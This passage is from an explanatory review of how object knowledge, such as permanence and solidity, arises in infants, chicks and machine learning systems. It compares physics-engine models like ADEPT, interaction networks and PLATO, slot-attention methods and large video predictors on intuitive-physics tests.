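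This experiment tested recognition. *Modeling Object Recognition in Newborn Chicks using Deep Neural Networks* (2021) reports that chicks reared with a single object also show object permanence. Some of the chicks in Wood's later experiments had never seen one object hide another. Training a network on what those chicks saw and then testing it with hidden objects would be a more direct test of whether permanence needs a prior. If the network failed where the chicks succeeded, a shortage of data couldn't explain the failure, because the chicks had seen no more than the network.

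### Are these learners free of object priors?

ZWM's objective is a prior, since it favours networks that treat the second frame as the first with things moved. But like V-JEPA's objective, it includes no knowledge of objects, such as that they are solid or hold together. The network learned from video that the rest of a mug moves when its handle does.

The nudging procedure is closer to object knowledge. It treats whatever moves together as one thing, the rule Kellman and Spelke's four-month-olds seemed to follow with the rod behind the block. Aw and colleagues compare such procedures to instructions without examples, and say that any system has to get its instructions from somewhere. That is fair, but an instruction to group things by their motion contains a good part of what Spelke means by cohesion. The test with the hand is better evidence of learning, because the network only has to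 predict a picture and nobody tells it how to divide the scene.

The training objective for the simulated chicks also comes close to building in an assumption that visible objects persist, though not hidden ones. It rewards a network for treating successive views as the same thing, and in a cage with only one object, those views usually show the same object.

Aw and colleagues accept that their model has innate parts. They call their position "architectural nativism", meaning that the architecture, the learning method and the procedures for asking questions are fixed in advance, while everything the network represents about the world comes from experience. They think this challenges theories that infants are born with extensive knowledge. It does so for cohesion and contact, at least by showing that such knowledge can be acquired another way. It does little yet to challenge Spelke's claims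 about permanence, continuity and solidity, which rest largely on events that happen behind screens.

### What evolution and the rest of a child's life might add

ZWM started from random settings, so Zador's point that a child inherits the results of evolution applies here too. Aw and colleagues suggest that evolution could have supplied the questioning procedures as fixed circuits compact enough for the genome to specify. They add that such structure wouldn't violate Sutton's bitter lesson, because it would itself be a product of evolution's long search.

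A child's innate knowledge matters most when we interpret a network's failures. If evolution supplied part of what infants know about hidden objects, a network that fails after 868 hours may have failed because it lacks that knowledge, not because it can't learn. Success is easier to interpret, because a network that starts from random settings has no innate knowledge. Orhan and Lake add that brains probably can't use these networks' training method, so if the brain's own method is weaker, infants might need innate knowledge even where networks don't.

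Children also turn their heads, choose what to look at, and pick things up. The networks of Orhan and Lake were passive, though they benefited from a view that a child had already chosen. *Toddlers' Active Gaze Behavior Supports Self-Supervised Object Learning* (2024) examined that benefit by comparing head-camera video cropped around where toddlers were looking with random crops. As its title indicates, the toddlers' gaze helped. Children also hear speech, which can help a network learn what things are called. *EgoBabyVLM* cites a model that learned to connect words with images from 61 hours of one child's recordings.

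It is less clear that learning object permanence requires touch or speech. Chiandetti and Vallortigara's chicks chose the right screen without having touched the object, and four-month-olds have handled very little and understand few words. Movement is a more plausible addition, because an infant who turns away and back sees the same things return and can sense that it turned. BabyView's cameras recorded head movements, so researchers could test this by training the same network with and without the movement data. But even the planned 4,000 hours of recordings won't include the first four months of life. If infants' expectations about hidden objects come from experience, they would have to learn them in those months.

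## How can object knowledge be built into a learning system?

Designers can build a lot of object knowledge into a system or only a little. They can write a program that already represents objects as solid and lasting, or they can give a network separate places to store information and let it learn from video what to put in each.

| Approach | What the designers supply | What the system works out |
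|---|---|---|
| Simulation of a known scene | The objects, their shapes and the laws of motion | Almost nothing |
| Simulation with learned vision | The laws of motion and a few rough shapes | How to find objects in a picture |
| Hand-written puzzle operations | Ways to pick out objects, and things to do with them | A short program for each puzzle |
| Learned motion of given objects | Each object's outline in every frame | How objects move and affect one another |
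| Slots | A set of entries that compete for parts of the picture | What the objects are, and often how they move |

### Simulating the scene

Video games contain a program called a physics engine. It keeps a list of the objects in a scene, with their shapes, positions and speeds, and repeatedly calculates where each will be a moment later. This design builds in permanence, because an object stays on the list when it is out of view, and solidity, because the collision rules keep objects from overlapping.

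Battaglia, Hamrick and Tenenbaum (2013) proposed in *Simulation as an engine of physical scene understanding* that people have a rough version of such an engine in their heads. They asked 13 people to rate how likely each of 60 towers of ten blocks was to fall. Then they ran an ordinary physics engine many times on each tower, shifting the blocks slightly at random and adding a light push, and took the average share of blocks that fell. These averages correlated with people's ratings at 0.92. When the engine had the exact positions and no push, the correlation was only 0.64. One tower was delicately balanced and would have stood, but people and the noisy engine both predicted that it would fall.

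The result is good evidence that people allow for uncertainty when they judge towers, but weaker evidence that they do so by simulation. *A dedicated mental resource for intuitive physics* (2023) points out that people could also reach such judgements by reasoning from general physical rules. *Life and Understanding* (2016) objects that the model relies on a ready-made software library, and asks what its success could tell us about the brain. An engineer can ignore both objections if the method works. However, the model was given the position of every block, which a robot would have to work out from a picture.

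ADEPT adds this step. Smith, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Modeling Expectation Violation in Intuitive Physics with Coarse Probabilistic Object Representations*, combined a physics engine with neural networks that find the objects. Spelke was one of the co-authors. When a ball rolls behind a screen, ADEPT works like this:

1. **Detect.** One network divides the frame into objects, and another estimates each one's size, position and speed. ADEPT treats screens as thin boxes and everything else as an ellipsoid.
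2. **Keep several hypotheses.** ADEPT stores many complete descriptions of the scene, each with a weight. In most of them, the ball is now behind the screen.
3. **Simulate.** The physics engine moves every description forward one step, with some random variation. Very occasionally, it also makes an object appear, disappear or change speed for no reason.
4. **Compare.** ADEPT checks how well each description fits the next frame. It doesn't penalise a description for containing a ball that the screen would hide.
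5. **Score surprise.** If w_m is the weight of description m, and p_m is the probability it gives to the new frame, then

   surprise = −log(Σ w_m p_m).

6. **Update.** Descriptions that fit well gain weight, and ADEPT replaces poor ones with copies of better ones.

Suppose descriptions with a ball behind the screen have 99 per cent of the weight, and descriptions in which it has vanished have 1 per cent. Let p be 0.9 for a description that fits what appears when the screen drops and 0.001 for one that doesn't. If the ball is there, the sum is about 0.89 and the surprise is 0.12. If the ball is gone, the sum is about 0.01 and the surprise is 4.6. The descriptions without a ball then hold about 90 per cent of the weight, so ADEPT has changed its estimate of the scene. If the simulation never allowed an object to vanish, no description would fit the new frame and ADEPT couldn't recover.

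A video's overall score is the score of its most surprising moment. On 1,512 test videos in eight scenarios, many based on infant experiments, ADEPT put 79 per cent of pairs in the right order. The best of three networks without explicit objects scored 63 per cent. When something vanished behind a screen, ADEPT was right 83 per cent of the time, and none of the others exceeded 52 per cent. The networks were trained on 1,000 videos of ordinary motion that contained no collisions or impossible events, so ADEPT's knowledge of solidity must have come from the engine.

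Smith and colleagues also asked 60 adults to rate how surprising 64 of the videos were. ADEPT came close to human accuracy in six of the eight scenarios. The team reports a root mean squared error of 0.40 between ADEPT's accuracy and people's, compared with 0.99 to 1.37 for the other networks. Accuracies lie between 0 and 1, so a root mean squared error can't be above 1. The figures may be totals over the eight scenarios, in which case the typical gap per scenario was about 0.14 for ADEPT and 0.35 to 0.48 for the others.

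ADEPT's mistakes mostly come from its hand-designed parts. In one video, a ball ended up on the wrong side of a wall. ADEPT detected the ball in the right place but kept its old estimate, because it measured the mismatch as a straight-line distance and didn't account for the wall. Because it represents shapes coarsely, it also misses many changes of shape, though the team points out that young infants often do too.

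### Hand-written objects for puzzles

What counts as an object is obvious in ADEPT's videos but depends on the puzzle in ARC-AGI's coloured grids. Two green cells that touch only at a corner may be one object in one puzzle and two in another.

FairlySymbolic, a puzzle solver with no neural network, therefore searches for a way to divide the grid and for the rule at the same time. In *Ceci n'est pas une pipe*, Favole, Squillero and colleagues (2026) based the solver's built-in concepts on Spelke's core knowledge. Each candidate solution has a parser that picks out objects, a program of up to five rules that changes them, and a component that draws the result. The designers wrote 55 types of action, such as sliding, recolouring and filling holes, and gave the parser 44 adjustable settings. The solver starts with a population of candidates, keeps the best, and makes new ones by altering and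 combining those.

One puzzle shows coloured dots and a grey bar. The solver found a parser that treats the bar as the largest object. It also found a two-rule program that slides every other object towards the largest one until it is blocked, then turns everything grey.

To guide the search, the solver gives partial credit. The error of an imperfect answer is

object error + 0.3 × cell error,

where the object error compares the number, colours, shapes and positions of the objects, and the cell error counts wrong cells. With this score, the solver got 184 of 400 training puzzles right in a short search. When it counted only the examples that it had reproduced perfectly, it got 153. Partial credit clearly helps, but Favole and colleagues don't report a version that scored cells alone, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from comparing objects.

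FairlySymbolic's developers used ConceptARC, a set of simpler puzzles sorted by concept, to find out which operations the system lacked, and then added them. Its accuracy on ConceptARC rose from 36.9 to 99.4 per cent, and the number of ARC-AGI-1 public evaluation puzzles it solved rose from 73 to 110 out of 400. On ARC-AGI-2 it solved 3 of 120 both before and after the change. One puzzle it still can't solve requires reading part of the grid as a colour key, and nobody had written an operation for that.

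That fits Sutton's argument, especially since GPT-6.2 has nearly solved ARC-AGI-2. The weak point, though, seems to be the hand-written operations, not the idea of an object. FairlySymbolic can divide a grid into objects in many ways, but it can apply only 55 types of operation to them.

### Learning how given objects behave

A designer can supply the objects and leave the physics to learning. Interaction networks, which Peter Battaglia and colleagues introduced in 2016, do this with two learned functions, f and g:

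next state of object i = g(state of i, Σ_j f(state of i, state of j)).

The function f calculates the effect of one object on another, and g combines these effects to predict what object i will do. Eight objects form 56 ordered pairs, and the same f handles all of them. Adding a ninth object requires no new parameters, and what the network learns from two colliding balls applies to any other pair. The design builds in the assumption that the world consists of objects that affect one another in pairs. The network still has to learn that objects are solid and that they have to touch to affect one another.

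PLATO combines an interaction network with a memory for each object. Piloto and colleagues trained it on 300,000 short computer-generated videos of things rolling, colliding, falling into containers and going behind a curtain. They tested it on new kinds of scene, with 5,000 sets of videos for each of five concepts. The flat network in this table stored the whole scene as one list, and its motion predictor had about four million more parameters than PLATO's. The figures are percentages correct, averaged over five training runs.

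| Concept | PLATO | Flat network |
|---|---|---|
| Continuity | 89.1 | 71 |
| Directional inertia (objects turn only in physically possible ways) | 72.7 | 69 |
| Persistence | 67.8 | 51 |
| Solidity | 71.9 | 50 |
| Unchangeableness (objects keep properties such as shape) | 65.6 | 49.3 |

The flat network performed at chance on persistence, solidity and unchangeableness. Its average score on inertia came within four points of PLATO's, but its results varied widely between runs. Susan Hespos, who ran the infant experiments with containers, told Scientific American that the comparison shows learning from experience goes far but has limits.

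However, the dataset also gave PLATO the objects' outlines and tracked them over time, so a ball kept its own entry while it was hidden. The flat networks had no entry for each object and couldn't use this tracking. The comparison therefore mixes the benefit of separate entries with the benefit of knowing that the ball coming out is the one that went in, which is a large part of what permanence requires. Piloto and colleagues reply that PLATO showed no surprise at impossible events before it was trained, despite having the outlines. This shows that the outlines alone weren't enough, but PLATO might still have needed them.

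The team also mentions early experiments in which the training videos were more like the test videos and PLATO's advantage over flat networks was considerably smaller. Separate entries may therefore matter most when a system faces something unlike its training data.

PLATO also did well with less data. It still averaged 75 per cent when the part that predicts motion learned from only 50,000 videos. Piloto and colleagues describe these videos as 28 hours of experience and the full 300,000 as about 52 days. These figures are inconsistent, because a sixth of 52 days is about 208 hours, but even 208 hours is much less than a five-month-old has been awake.

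PLATO also handled ADEPT's videos without further training, although they contain unfamiliar objects such as rabbits and bowling pins. It got 97 per cent right on the longer version of the rotating-screen scene and 76.5 per cent on the ball and the wall, compared with ADEPT's 73 and 68. So a network that had learned its physics could match a system with a physics engine, at least when it didn't have to find the objects itself.

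### Letting the network find the objects

Slot attention removes the need for outlines. Locatello, Weissenborn and colleagues (2020), in *Object-Centric Learning with Slot Attention*, designed it to sort a picture into a small number of slots without anyone labelling the objects. It works like this:

1. An image network turns the picture into features, one list of numbers for each small patch.
2. Each slot starts with random numbers from the same distribution, so no slot is reserved for any type of object.
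3. For each patch i and slot j, the program calculates a match,

   m_ij = (k_i · q_j) / √D,

   where k_i and q_j are learned summaries of the patch and the slot, each D numbers long.
4. It divides each patch among the slots:

   share_ij = e^(m_ij) / Σ_l e^(m_il), where the sum covers all the slots.

5. Each slot receives an average of the patches, weighted by its shares:

   update_j = Σ_i share_ij v_i / Σ_i share_ij, where v_i is the content of patch i.

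6. A small recurrent network combines the update with what the slot already contained. Steps 3 to 6 run three times.

The slots compete for each patch because their shares of it add up to one. Suppose a red patch matches slot A with a score of 2 and slot B with a score of 0. A gets 88 per cent of the patch and B gets 12. A then becomes redder, so next time it might match the patch with a score of 3, which would raise its share to 95 per cent and cut B's to 5. In ordinary attention, each slot's weights add up to one across the patches instead, so both slots could concentrate on the same red ball.

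The network learns by redrawing the picture. A decoder draws each slot's part separately and combines the parts, and training reduces the difference between the result and the original. On three sets of simple computer-generated pictures, the groupings scored 98.8, 91.3 and 99.5 per cent for agreement with the true objects, excluding the background. When Locatello and colleagues replaced slot attention with a standard network layer, the scores fell to 60.4, 60.3 and 25.1 per cent.

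This method builds in less object knowledge than PLATO. Its designers assume that a scene consists of several things that can be described in the same format, and the network learns which patches belong together. But the method was made for single pictures, so it includes nothing about motion or permanence.

### Keeping a slot for something hidden

Video versions carry the slots from one frame to the next. *Object-Centric World Models Meet Monte Carlo Tree Search* (2026) explains that SAVi (2022) learns by predicting how each part of the picture moves, and that its successor, SAVi++, learns by predicting depth. SlotFormer (2023) learns how whole sets of slots change over time, so it can predict future frames.

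Carrying a slot forward isn't enough to remember a hidden object. When a ball goes behind a screen, its slot no longer matches any patch well, so its shares of the patches are all tiny. But step 5 divides by the total of those shares, so the slot still receives a full-sized update, made up of bits of screen and background. Unless the recurrent network learns to ignore this update, the slot will gradually shift from representing the ball to representing something visible.

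Loci-Looped, which Manuel Traub and colleagues published in 2024, deals with this problem directly. Each slot has a gate that can take any value from 0 to 1, and

new content = gate × what the frame shows + (1 − gate) × what the slot predicts.

When a ball is in view, Loci-Looped can keep a gate open so that the slot representing the ball follows the picture. When the ball is hidden, the gate can close, and the slot continues from its prediction of where the ball should be. The network learns from video when to close the gate. Xie and Alanwar list it among models with built-in permanence, but only the ability to continue without input is built in. Comparing Loci-Looped with the same slot model without the gate would separate the benefit of expecting objects to persist from the benefit of representing objects separately.

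Some designers of tracking systems have instead built object permanence into the training objective. OPNet, by Aviv Shamsian and colleagues (2020), learns to locate a target in computer-generated videos where cones can cover it and carry it away. The training data gives the target's position even when it is hidden. One part of the network selects which visible object to follow, and another predicts where the target is, so OPNet can switch to following the cone when it covers the target. PermaTrack, by Pavel Tokmakov and colleagues (2021), adds a spatial memory to a system for tracking objects such as cars and pedestrians. It is also trained partly on computer-generated video, because people can't reliably mark the position of a hidden object.

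These trackers show that ordinary networks can learn to follow hidden objects when training labels give the objects' positions. Xie and Alanwar and the WROP team found much the same when they trained on synthetic scenes. But such labels are a strong form of built-in knowledge. A tracker trained to keep reporting a car behind a lorry has learned that cars persist, and it may not keep track of a coin in a closed hand.

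### Slots and real scenes

Most of these successes come from clean, computer-generated scenes, where each object tends to have one colour and a sharp edge. Objects in real images are harder to separate. *ContextFusion and Bootstrap* (Tian, Yang and colleagues, 2025) argues that slot attention relies too much on low-level features and misses the contours and shapes of whole objects. For example, it may put a person's shirt and face in different slots.

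The number of slots also matters. *Sensitivity of Slot-Based Object-Centric Models to their Number of Slots* (2023) describes two common failures: a model splits one object among several slots, or it merges several objects into one slot. It also discusses whether a tree is a single object or whether each branch and leaf counts separately. The answer depends on the task, so no fixed number of slots suits every task. Spelke's account avoids part of this problem, since infants seem to pick out whatever moves together.

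Slot models improved on real pictures when designers changed what the slots had to reproduce. DINOSAUR (2023) reconstructs the features of a large image network trained on unlabelled pictures, instead of the original pixels. But *On the Transfer of Object-Centric Representation Learning* (Didolkar, Zadaianchuk and colleagues, 2025) notes that researchers have mostly tested such methods on the kinds of scene used in training. And if slots work on real scenes only when they use features from a large network, much of their success comes from general learning from a lot of data.

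Segmentation models are a more direct threat because they could find the objects in place of slots. Systems such as SAM 2 can outline objects in pictures unlike any they were trained on, and a program can then process each outlined object separately. PLATO now gets its outlines from the dataset, but a good segmentation model could supply them instead. The program would still need a separate entry for each object. A hidden ball has no outline, so a program that started again from each frame's outlines would lose its record of the ball. It has to keep an entry for the ball and connect it with the right outline later.

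The Zero-shot World Model found outlines without slots, so slots aren't the only way to learn outlines either. The better argument for slots is that they should help a system predict and act in unfamiliar situations. According to the 2026 paper *Evaluating Object-Centric Models beyond Object Discovery*, researchers have rarely tested this, and have mostly checked whether the models can find objects and answer simple questions about them.

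### Do slots help a system to plan?

*Better Slots, Better Worlds* (Nazirjonov, Prasanna and colleagues, 2026) tested whether slots help with planning. Its world model predicts how a set of slots will change after each action, and a planner uses these predictions to choose actions. In the main task, PushT, the system must push a T-shaped block into a target position.

They first varied the quality of the slots by building world models on copies of a slot network from different stages of its training, keeping everything else the same. Success at PushT rose with how well the slots separated objects (a correlation of 0.96), until the slots were good and further improvement made little difference. The best version succeeded 84.7 per cent of the time, compared with 74.7 per cent for one that used an older slot network, which broke objects into pieces. The later copies had also trained for longer,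 so they may have been better in ways other than separating objects. In a second task, moving cubes in three dimensions, success levelled off early.

Nazirjonov and colleagues also tested an idea from Causal-JEPA, a slot model co-authored by LeCun. During training, Causal-JEPA hides whole slots and predicts them from the others, which should teach it how objects interact. This helped only when the slots were poor and the model also received information about the robot's own position. With good slots, the model did about as well without the hiding or the position information.

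The most useful comparison is with two world models that have no slots. All three models had to plan after changes they hadn't seen in training, such as new object colours. The slot model performed best. DINO-WM, which uses features from a similar pretrained image network without dividing them into objects, was only moderately worse. LeWM, which learned everything from scratch and stores each scene as one list of numbers, failed badly. Pretraining on many images therefore seems to explain most of the robustness, with slots adding a smaller benefit. All three models failed when an object's shape changed, because shape affects how an object moves when pushed. None of these tests required a model to remember something hidden.

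Later work suggests that slots work best as one part of a representation. *GOLeWM* (November 2026) describes a world model that learns its slots and their motion together, without being given object outlines or using a pretrained network. The model predicts each slot and a summary of the whole scene. Its slots gave the most accurate positions of any method in the comparison, but success at PushT fell sharply when the summary prediction was removed. *Slot-JEPA* (2026) keeps the content of its slots fixed while it predicts where each one will be, and warns that a slot may not correspond to a physical object.

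Other designers are adding more physics to slots. *MOSH-WM* (2026) describes a model whose predictions are encouraged, but not forced, to follow the form of equations physicists use for systems that conserve energy. A soft constraint like this is safer than a strict rule because real objects lose energy to friction, and the model can depart from the constraint when the data don't fit it.

### Has scale overtaken built-in objects?

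The results so far depend on the test, and on PLATO's own dataset general video predictors haven't caught up. *Probing Where Surprise Happens* reports that the original large V-JEPA scored about 68 to 73 per cent on continuity, where PLATO scored 89. On directional inertia, all four V-JEPA models scored below 50 per cent, compared with PLATO's 73. But PLATO was given the objects' outlines and had trained on videos made with the same software, while the V-JEPA models had neither advantage. The two studies also measured surprise differently.

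A physics engine no longer seems to give much of an advantage on the object permanence videos in IntPhys. ADEPT, which has one, scored 73 per cent in 2019, after its designers retrained its vision on similar scenes. V-JEPA 2, which has no physics engine or slots, scored 72 per cent on the corrected version of the benchmark, though the videos aren't exactly the same.

Neither comparison holds the training data constant, so neither can separate the effect of built-in objects from the effect of scale. Separating them would require training matched networks, with and without slots, on increasing amounts of the same natural video, and testing both on objects that go out of sight. If the network without slots needed ten times as much video to reach the same accuracy, slots would be useful for a robot with little data, but if the gap in accuracy disappeared after a few hundred hours of video, there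 would be little reason to build them in.
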